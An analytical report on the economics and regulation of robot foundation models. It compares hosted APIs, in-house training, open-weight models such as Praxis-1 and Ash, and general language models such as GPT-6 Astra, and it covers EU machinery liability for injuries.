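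This part of the comparison with OpenAI is convincing, because Physical Intelligence can't learn enough about dairies, laundries and construction sites to serve them all, just as OpenAI didn't write every accounting program. Xia has a commercial interest in the argument, since Anvil sells to the companies that would serve those industries, but the list of early users supports it.

The comparison is weaker on failures, because a robot's failure usually harms its owner more than a bad answer harms a reader. Xia likens today's robot models to the early days of Copy.ai, a startup whose users asked for five marketing taglines at a time and could throw four away. The first profitable robot applications will probably be tasks where a failed attempt also does little harm, such as folding towels.

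Robotics customers also use varied hardware, whereas every GPT-3 customer sent text. Li notes that when Dream Labs fine-tuned its model for a range of simulated robots, most got better at following instructions, but some didn't. If a customer's robot doesn't improve, the provider may have to pay engineers to find out why.

The work at each site also slows growth. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses wait to see how others fare or don't want to change how they work. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, and commercial versions were shipping 15 years later. Businesses are similarly reluctant to adopt robots, which also can't be copied for free. A company selling a successful writing tool can add a thousand customers in a day, but Ultra has to ship a robot to each new workstation.

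For integrators, that slowness is partly an advantage. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could ask it for taglines directly, and startups that had done little more than pass requests to GPT-3 had to compete with their own supplier. But a laundry that signed up with Physical Intelligence to get its shirts folded would still need the robot arms, the table and someone to call when a sleeve gets caught.

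## What robot makers gain and risk by buying the model

A company that designs robot arms has usually relied on others to program them. Now it can train its own model, rent one through an API, or rent one until it sells enough robots to pay for training its own. Renting is probably the fastest way to get a useful robot to customers, but a competitor with cheaper arms can rent the same model and offer the same abilities.

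### A useful robot without a research team

New robots have what Dream Labs calls a chicken-and-egg problem. People won't buy a robot until it is useful, making it useful takes data from that particular robot, and the data comes only once enough people use it. Few people would buy a pair of robot arms just to control them by hand. Self-driving systems avoided the problem because cars were useful without autonomy, so millions of people drove them and produced the data.

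Suppose a company of eight people builds a folding robot for laundries. If it rents a model that folds acceptably well from the start, it can sell its first robots and use their recordings to improve the next ones. It needs staff who can record demonstrations and learn from failures, as Almond's did, but not a research team. Ten machine-learning engineers at $12,500 a month each would cost $1.5 million a year before any computing. At Dream Labs' list price, the same money would pay for the model to run 250 robots full-time.

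Physical Intelligence researchers Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an investor's podcast, that a lack of intelligence has held robotics back more than hardware has. If they are right, a better model would let makers get far more out of many existing robots without redesigning them. But *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) lists mechanical hands among the lasting limits because they are still far less dexterous than a person's, and a better model won't make up for a clumsy gripper.

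### When competitors rent the same model

Physical Intelligence wants its model to control "any robot to do any task". The closer it gets to that goal, the less it matters to a laundry which company makes its robot arms. Dream Labs already shows one model controlling robots from Trossen, ARX and Rethink Robotics. It also counts seven wheeled, two-armed robots that cost less than $15,000, a price tier that barely existed a year ago. If a $2,000 pair of arms folds as well as an $8,000 pair, the maker of the more expensive pair has to justify the price difference.

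Durability could justify the higher price. If the cheap pair wears out after a year of full-time folding and the expensive pair lasts five years, the expensive pair costs $1,600 a year, $400 less than the cheap pair. Breakdowns widen the gap. A robot that folds at half a worker's speed does about $10 worth of work an hour, so a two-week wait for a spare part costs the laundry $800.

Precision has become a weaker selling point for robot makers, because it helps much less with handling shirts than with scripted work. It still matters for jobs like plugging in a connector.

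Better sensors may not help a robot maker that rents its model, because the model uses only the inputs it was trained on, which may be only a few camera views. A maker that added touch sensors to the gripper would pay for them on every robot but get no benefit from them until a provider trained a model to use them.

Compatibility with the leading models may matter more than any of these. π0.7 could fold shirts with UR5e arms partly because it had trained on those arms for other tasks, and a small maker's arms probably aren't in anyone's training data. Some makers are already working with providers, including Anvil Robotics and AgiBot, which are beta testers for Dream Labs. A maker could also copy the joints and camera positions of a popular arm so that the model performs well on the copy too. This would please customers but make the robot easier to replace.

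Service is the advantage a distant rival would find hardest to match. If a robot stops on a Saturday with laundry waiting, the owner will pay extra for a maker that sends someone with a spare gripper. Weave and Ultra run their robots at customers' sites, so they are much less exposed to such rivals than a company that only ships robot arms.

Consumers may choose a robot for reasons unrelated to its foundation model. Hugging Face's Microduck, a $399 robot that waddles and roller-skates, sold more than 10,000 units within four days of its launch in August. Dream Labs says the robot's main job is to be delightful and cute, qualities a competitor can't buy through an API.

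### Why Figure and Genesis AI build both

The humanoid robot maker Figure worked with OpenAI on robot models until February 2025, then took the work in-house. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company can't outsource its AI, just as it can't outsource its hardware.

Figure's latest robot, Figure 03, shows why a robot maker might prefer to train its own model rather than rent one. It has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Figure can train its model on those inputs as soon as the hardware exists, while a maker that rents has to persuade a provider to support them. A humanoid maker may also find little to rent, since models like Dream-1 control only arms and grippers.

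Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no training data. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the entire task. Helix 2.5 succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without the new pretraining. It also needed half as much task-specific data as its predecessor did for a comparable behavior.

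This is a large improvement on a hard test, but it doesn't show that building the robot and model together helps. Both systems ran on the same robot, so the jump from 8% to 56% came from the pretraining. Much of that pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. In ten days, Figure therefore collects about as much as the half a million hours Generalist reported for GEN-1. A company that has never built a robot could collect the same recordings, and Generalist does something similar. The result is evidence that large data sets help, and a shared model could use them equally well.

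A test of whether it helps to design the robot and its model together would keep the training data fixed and change the hardware. Figure could train one version of Helix with the palm cameras and fingertip sensors and another without them, then run both in the same homes. If the first version did much better, a robot maker would have good reason to want control of both the hardware and the model.

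Few companies could afford to copy Figure. It has committed $3.5 billion to AI infrastructure, several times what Generalist has raised in total. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that makers worldwide will ship about 82,000 humanoids this year. Even if Figure sold all of them, that would be about $43,000 per robot. Figure can spread the cost over several years of sales, but a company with eight staff and one folding robot can't.

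Figure evidently doesn't think its hardware is interchangeable. It recently destroyed most of its Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel, partly to protect the proprietary parts.

Genesis AI is at an earlier stage. It has a waitlist for a robot called Eno and plans the first customer deployments by the end of 2026. In May it published GENE-26.5, on what it calls human-level manipulation, and Genesis World 1.0, on simulation. Simulation is a plausible reason to build both the robot and the model, because a company that designs its own robot knows the exact dimensions and motor behavior it has to simulate. But only tests at customers' sites can show whether this makes Eno better than a similar robot with a rented model.

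### What a provider can change

Physical Intelligence says it can update the models behind its API rapidly. This could both help and harm a maker with 200 robots in laundries. A new version might fold better on average but swing the left arm wider and hit a shelf in one laundry, and the maker might only learn about it when the customer complains.

Testing takes a while because good robots rarely fail. If the robots spoil 1% of shirts with the old version of the model and 2% with the new one, the maker would have to fold about 2,300 shirts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At thirty shirts an hour, ten robots could do this in about a day per version. That is practical once a quarter but not once a week.

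The maker therefore needs a way to keep its robots on the old version while it tests the new one. Dream Labs' sample code requests a model by name, but this gives little protection unless the provider also promises to keep the same weights under that name and to keep serving them for an agreed period.

A provider can also withdraw the service. Suppliers can change quickly, as Covariant's customers saw when Amazon hired the company's founders. If a hosted model disappeared, all 200 folding robots would stop within seconds, and the maker would owe its customers working machines. A company that sells a robot with five years of support is relying on its provider to last that long. A maker can reduce this risk by keeping a tested, downloadable model ready, even if it folds more slowly.

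The provider could also start selling folding robots itself. The cheap arms that help an eight-person company enter the market would help its supplier too, and Skild AI already deploys its own model at customers' sites. A provider can also see from usage data which customers' robots are busy all day, and therefore which uses are likely to be profitable. A large maker might negotiate a promise that the provider will stay out of laundries for a few years, but a small one probably has to rely on serving laundries better than the provider does.

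### Renting first and building later

The middle option is to rent a model for the first few hundred robots and train a replacement once sales can pay for a team. The replacement only has to fold laundry on one kind of robot, which is a far smaller job than matching Helix or π0.7. The maker could also start from an open model.

Renting a model first and building one later works only if the company prepares from the beginning. It should keep its own copy of every demonstration and failure, and check that its contract allows it to train on them. It should also record data from sensors that the rented model doesn't use. If the robot has palm cameras, three years of their images could give the company's own model training data that no provider has.

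Deciding when to switch to an in-house model is harder. At 250 robots, the API fees would pay for ten engineers, but the maker would also have to pay for computers and keep its model competitive. A provider that learns from kitchens, warehouses and farms may keep improving faster than a team with data only from shirts, so the maker's model could be better in the first year but worse by the third. It would be safer to test the new model on a few robots while the others use the rented one, and to switch the rest only after the new model has performed better for several months.

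### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a worker reaches under the robot's arms to pick up a shirt it dropped, and one of the arms, following a command from another company's data center, breaks her wrist.

In the European Union, a machine's manufacturer normally answers to regulators for its safety. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive and applies from January 20, 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept that date. The same date appears in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), issued in August by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, and in *Webinar*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE.

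The manufacturer must assess the risks, document the design and sign a declaration of conformity. Signing makes the manufacturer responsible for the machine's compliance. Which company counts as the manufacturer depends on what each one sells. ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, similarly divides the work between robot makers (Part 1) and integrators (Part 2) (ManufacturingTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025).

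| Company | What it supplies | Under the Machinery Regulation | ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | Bare arms with no set job | Maker of "partly completed machinery", with narrower duties | Part 1 |
| Integrator | A folding system under its own name | Manufacturer | Part 2 |
| Laundry | A system it builds for its own use | Manufacturer | Part 2 |
| Model provider | A folding model over a network | Usually no manufacturer's duties | Neither part |

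A maker can't avoid these duties by shipping a folding robot without its model. Under the regulation, a machine that lacks only the software for its intended job still counts as machinery.

The regulation covers software that a company sells separately only if the software is sold to perform a safety function, such as detecting people, so the provider of a folding model isn't covered. The maker or integrator is therefore responsible for a machine whose movements come from a model it can't inspect.

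The practical answer is to make the robot safe whatever the server sends, since even a very good model will sometimes be wrong. A controller on site can limit the arms' speed and force, and a light curtain can stop them when someone reaches in. The regulation effectively requires something like this, because neither communication with a remote device nor the loss of a network connection may create a hazard, and the robot mustn't drop what it is holding when the connection fails.

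Keeping the model out of the safety system also simplifies approval. If machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment. Otherwise the maker of a folding robot can usually do the assessment itself. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that changes only when the provider updates it.

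A model update can shift responsibility for a robot from its maker to the model provider, because whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine becomes its manufacturer, and the modification can be digital. But the test is narrow. The change must be one the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require certain kinds of new protective measures, such as guards that involve changing the safety control system. A provider that doubled the speed of a robot's arms without warning might meet this test. A maker that advertises regular model updates has planned for them, so it would probably remain responsible for their effects.

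After an accident, investigators need to know which model was running. The regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and to keep evidence of changes to it, but a hosted model isn't installed on the machine. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a worker and leaves no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A folding robot could also fail without leaving a record of the cause, so its maker should store the model version, the images sent to the model and the movements it returned, even where the law doesn't clearly require it.

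The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by August 2, 2028. Trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves protections for workers unsettled for two years. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) replies in effect that the general safety requirements still apply in full.

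The relevant requirements for the folding robot are the general ones. The amendment's preamble says that an AI system meant only for automation doesn't perform a safety function. The amendment's definition of a safety component is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could describe a model that moves a heavy arm. But the Department for the Economy's document says the AI is high-risk only if the machine is also in one of the regulation's listed categories, such as certain circular saws and vehicle lifts. A folding robot normally isn't, and the UK government expects few machines to qualify.

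ISO 10218 now places more requirements on hardware companies. Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says that every robot maker has gaps to close. Part 1 also adds cybersecurity requirements, according to The Robot Report. These matter more when a robot receives its movements over a network. Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). A worker reaching for a dropped shirt is a clear example.

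Meeting the standard may not satisfy the new regulation. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the old directive. It will give the same presumption for the new regulation only if the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal. Home robots need separate attention because ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists consumer service among the non-industrial uses.

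Liability law and the contracts between the companies, not these rules, determine who pays for the worker's broken wrist. Before shipping a robot, the maker should get the provider's written agreement on who pays if a model update causes an injury, and check whether the provider has the insurance to honor it.

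## Open weights and general-purpose language models as alternatives

Robot makers will keep paying for hosted models only if those models remain better value than the alternatives. A company that already keeps a downloadable model in case its provider goes out of business may question why it pays the provider at all. In autumn 2026, two alternatives improved quickly. Free robot models became more capable and small enough to run on the robot. General-purpose language models, which companies mostly buy for writing and coding, took the top two places in a ranking of robot controllers.

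### Praxis-1 and what it can do for free

Runway, a company best known for generating video, released the weights of its world action model on November 11 under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use, according to its *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). The release includes fine-tuning code. Qualcomm's *Pi0.5*, a listing for the older Physical Intelligence model, gives the same license, so a laundry could use either model to fold customers' shirts without paying for the model.

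Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 46.2% of attempts on RoboLab-120, Nvidia's set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%, Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. With 1,200 attempts per model, chance alone could explain Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action but not its lead over π0.5. Runway's comparison leaves out π0.7 and GEN-1.5, the models that matter most to someone deciding whether to pay for an API.

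The evidence from real robots is more limited. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Noble Machines gave Praxis-1 thirty minutes of examples of handling planks in a warehouse, and that the company's humanoid robot then cleared a disordered pile in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Still, half an hour of examples is very little for a free model on a legged robot.

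In an experiment by Runway, pretraining on ordinary web video worked about as well as pretraining on video of people steering robots. Runway pretrained one model on each kind of video, fine-tuned both, and measured how far from the target each placed an object. The average error was 16.1 centimeters for the web video model and 16.0 for the robot video model. Neither was accurate enough for practical use, but if the result holds for better models, providers that have spent heavily on private robot video will have less protection against free rivals. However, the experiment compared only video, and recordings of the robot's own movements may still be hard to replace.

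Ultra, the warehouse-packing startup that uses Physical Intelligence's API, is also a Runway launch partner and has run Praxis-1 on its own robots. It may use the free model only for research or as a bargaining tool. But Ultra is an experienced customer that already had access to a leading hosted model, and it still thought the free one was worth testing.

### Ash and running the model on the robot

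A small mobile robot has room for only a small computer. On December 4 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Ash-Droid and Ash-Libero, two versions of π0.5 that it shrank by about 60%.

Both Ash models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small board with 8 GB of memory. π0.5 has 3.62 billion parameters, which take up about 7.2 GB at two bytes each and leave almost no room for anything else. The Ash models need about 2.9 GB. These sizes come from Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an AI-written summary of Multiverse's post. Multiverse says π0.5 ran out of memory on the board but acknowledges that engineers from PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, had got it running there with a custom setup.

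EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) gives the scores, all from simulation:

| Test | π0.5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in simulated homes (Allen Institute for AI) | 20.5% | 30.8% (Ash-Droid) |
| 120 tabletop tasks (Nvidia's RoboLab) | 30.6% | 41.8% (Ash-Droid) |
| 20 groups of tasks with altered scenes or instructions | 53.7% | 58.1% (Ash-Libero) |

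Multiverse says most of the household gain came from extra training data rather than compression, and a comparison in Barlark's summary shows this. A full-size π0.5 with further training on simulated data scored 29.9% on the household tasks, almost the same as Ash-Droid. On the altered tasks, the compressed model scored 53.9% after some repair training, matching the original, and fine-tuning on similar variations produced the rest of the gain. For a robot maker, the more useful result is that compression barely reduced performance in these tests. Multiverse also used benchmark results to choose which versions to release, which tends to inflate the scores.

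Ash-Droid scores 41.8% on RoboLab, not far below the 46.2% that Runway reports for Praxis-1, a model nearly 18 times its size. Each company ran its own tests, and their scores for π0.5 differed slightly, so the gap is only approximate.

Running the model on the robot avoids network delay, but it can still be slower than using a hosted model. On the Jetson board, an Ash model takes about 250 milliseconds per decision. A hosted π0.5 that takes 97 milliseconds to compute could answer in about 200 milliseconds over a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheaper hobbyist computer, Ash-Droid needs 7.1 seconds per decision, too long to react to a falling cup before it hits the floor.

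At about 5 joules per decision, the model uses around 20 watts, or 40 kilowatt-hours over 2,000 hours. That electricity costs $6 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $6,000 for Dream Labs' API at its list price. A robot with its model on board also keeps working when the connection drops.

Microsoft researchers argue the opposite. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) reports that moving computation off the robot can improve both task success and efficiency, and can support more demanding models. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud computing, but the argument is sensible, since a board that fits inside a small robot will always limit the size of the model. Open weights don't determine where a model runs. Praxis-1 runs on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a more powerful robot computer, and the company Reactor also offers it as a hosted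 service. If several companies host the same free model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of computing.

### What a user of open weights still has to build

Free weights leave users with a lot of work, which is partly why Physical Intelligence offers an API. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot computers, shows some of this work. The user sets up an isolated software environment, configures the programs to connect to each other and chooses a configuration for the robot. A later step uses sample data to prepare a faster, lower-precision version of the model. The tutorial's worked example is a simulated benchmark, and another configuration is for a particular research arm. Someone who follows every step correctly will have a running model, but it won't have been trained on data from the laundry's robot. They still have to fine-tune it, connect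 it to the arms and write the program that plays back its movements.

Computing for fine-tuning is fairly cheap. ashley77's *Pi0.5 HSR V1* describes adapting π0.5 to the HSR, a mobile robot with one arm, in about 21 hours on two H100 processors. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that run cost about $126. At the same rate, the run by Black and colleagues, which used eight processors for a day, would cost less than $600. The harder part was probably deciding which recordings to use, a problem that an API doesn't remove. ashley77 kept 70,000 out of 2.5 million.

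Most of the cost of using free weights is therefore the pay of the engineer who maintains them. Suppose an integrator needs half the time of an engineer who costs $12,500 a month, which comes to $75,000 a year. At $3 an hour, Dream Labs' API costs $6,000 a year per robot, so the engineer is cheaper from 13 robots up. At 75 cents an hour, the engineer is cheaper only with more than 50 robots. A startup with three robots should rent, and a company with several hundred has a strong reason to at least try a free model.

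The hosted model also has to do better work. With fifty robots, the engineer costs $1,500 per robot, $4,500 less than the API. A robot that folds at half a worker's speed does about $20,000 worth of work a year, so the hosted model would have to make it about 23% more productive to justify the difference. That is quite possible, since GEN-1 folded boxes almost three times as fast as π0 in Generalist's tests. But π0 was already old by then, and the integrator would now compare the hosted model with Praxis-1 or Ash.

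Chipmakers are also making free models easier to use. Intel has split π0.5 across one of its processors so that the graphics unit handles images and language and a separate AI unit generates the movements. Nvidia publishes tutorials as well as models. One tutorial, Jetson AI Lab's *cosmos3 edge*, covers a small Nvidia model that runs on the robot's computer and outputs 32 movements per request. Both companies earn money by selling chips for robots, whoever made the model, so they have good reason to keep doing this.

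Free open-weight models may also appeal to customers for reasons other than price. A factory that runs its own model can keep its recordings on site and use the same version for years, so nobody outside the company can change how a robot moves after it has passed its safety tests.

### How GPT-6 Astra steers an arm

The other alternative is a model that wasn't built specifically for robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The following week, OpenAI robotics employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good. Other people showed Astra slicing cucumbers, moving blocks and solving a simulated Rubik's Cube.

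Engineers have connected language models to robots since before ChatGPT, usually to plan tasks. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a request into steps. For a request to clean up a spill, the steps would be to fetch a rag and go to the spill. Other software then had to move the arm, which proved harder.

Astra can do both. It looks at the scene and specifies where the gripper should go, much as RT-2 did with its seven numbers. For the shirt, it might choose a point on the left cuff, command the gripper to close there, and then choose where to carry the cuff. After the arm moves, Astra looks at the result and chooses the next movement. It was briefly the top-rated model on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5.

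But Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. In 2023, the largest version of RT-2 issued one to three commands a second, which was too slow for many tasks. Painting suits a slow controller because the paper stays still and the model can inspect each attempt before starting another. A shirt hanging from two grippers keeps swinging during the pause, and a parcel on a moving conveyor travels out of reach.

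Astra is also far too large to run on a robot. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that it can't take over all of robotics because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually be very good at both reasoning and movement. Both may be right, since Shen's objections are mostly about the current model and Zhang was talking about future ones.

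### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground, a company that markets evaluations to model developers, combines the results of many robot benchmarks into one rating per model. The ratings work like those in chess. If one model's rating is higher than another's by D points, its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark are

odds = 10^(D/400)

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On November 23, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 2,051 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was second. π0, the best model in the index in October 2024, has about 1,250. The 800-point gap gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1.

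These odds measure how likely one model is to outscore the other, not how well either does the task. A model that finishes 12% of its tasks outscores one that finishes 10%, and a model's rating can rise a lot before the robot is useful to a laundry.

The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, it rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. On precision tasks, the leader's odds rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. This is very fast progress, although the robot can still fail one time in five at a task counted in the 43%.

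The two leading models may be good at robotics because their developers trained them for it. Language models usually control robots by writing code, and among 21 of them, those that were better at coding mostly had higher robot ratings. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Measures of general intelligence don't explain these gaps. Playground believes that AI companies are fine-tuning their models for robots, but says public results can't establish the cause. If Playground is right, much larger companies are deliberately competing with Physical Intelligence and Generalist.

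The results on real robots are less encouraging. On the hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best language model finished about one in ten. Including failed attempts, each finished task took around 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. An hour of attempts would cost $230, compared with $3 for Dream Labs' API and $20 for a worker.

Playground projects that if progress since September continues for a year, the top model will finish about nine in ten of these tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection relies on three months that included an unusual jump, when the two leading models added 281 points in eight days. Both projections assume that the cost of each attempt stays the same, and that models become cheaper per completed task only by failing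 less often. At that cost per attempt, even a perfect controller would cost more than ten times as much per hour as a person. The price of each attempt would also have to fall for general models to compete in ordinary laundries and warehouses. It may, because language models have often become cheaper.

### Replacing the robot model or planning for it

General-purpose language models could take over the provider's role. An integrator would then send its camera images to OpenAI or Anthropic instead of Physical Intelligence, while its work at the site would stay the same. The market would still have the structure predicted in the October thesis, but different companies would profit from it.

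For that to happen, general models need to become much faster as well as cheaper. An AI company could use its largest model to train a smaller, faster one to run on robots, or fine-tune a vision-language model on robot data, as Google did for RT-2. Google DeepMind already has a separate model family, Gemini Robotics. It updated these models in November and said it was testing them in humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines, according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026).

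The other possibility is a division of labor like SayCan's, in which a general model plans and a specialized model moves the arms. The general model could decide that a stained shirt belongs in another basket, while the specialized model did the folding. This would cost far less than having the general model control every movement. If running the general model continuously costs $230 an hour, using it for 36 seconds of planning per hour would cost $2.30. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that GPT-6 had helped bring breakthroughs in robot task planning and navigation, which fits this arrangement.

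The specialized model doesn't have to come from Physical Intelligence or Generalist. Shen points out that a robot would probably need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. If a free model like Ash moved the arms well enough, an integrator could pay an AI company for a little planning and wouldn't have to pay a specialized provider. Specialized providers would keep customers who need movements that free models handle badly, such as folding thin or slippery fabric quickly.

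General models could also hurt the specialized providers without controlling robots. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. A coding agent could probably do some of the setup in Nvidia's tutorial. If that cut the engineering time an integrator needs from half of one person's time to a tenth, the annual cost would fall from $75,000 to $15,000, and a free model would become cheaper than Dream Labs' list price at three robots instead of 13.

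The bills of companies like Ultra would be better evidence of which arrangement wins than benchmark ratings, which depend mostly on whether a task is finished and little on what it costs. A company that has access to hosted, free and general models, and pays for its own mistakes, will probably find the cheapest workable combination before any ranking shows it.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Some Chinese AI companies known for cheap, downloadable language models are now hiring robotics researchers. DeepSeek has advertised for researchers to give its models "eyes and a body", according to InternetUA, which cites a Financial Times report of December 4. MiniMax is advertising similar jobs. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, and its rival Z.ai already have small robotics teams.

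The job advertisements suggest that these companies want their models to control robots as well as plan for them. DeepSeek is looking for people who understand robot control and can improve a model using results from simulation or real robots, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026).

DeepSeek has also invested in hardware. *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* (Dina, 2026) reported DeepSeek's stake in Unitree in August. The stake is about 2%, worth roughly $21 million, and the two companies agreed to work together on AI models for humanoids, according to *教完聊天教干活* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026). In October DeepSeek joined Grid Robotics' first funding round. A 2% stake gives DeepSeek little control over Unitree, but working with a large robot maker could give it data and a place to test its models.

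Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. These companies mostly concentrate on getting their own machines to run reliably, and 凤凰AI研究院 reports that some in the industry hope AI companies will supply one model for many brands. Physical Intelligence is trying to do something close to this, and the manufacturers are a large group of potential customers.

None of this is a product yet. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro controls robots about as well as its coding scores predict, and shows no sign of the extra robot skill that Playground found in the two leading models. But DeepSeek's August funding round was for $8 billion, several times what Physical Intelligence was trying to raise in October. If DeepSeek or Moonshot trains a good robot model and releases the weights, as both have done with their language models, integrators could download a general model and run it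 themselves.
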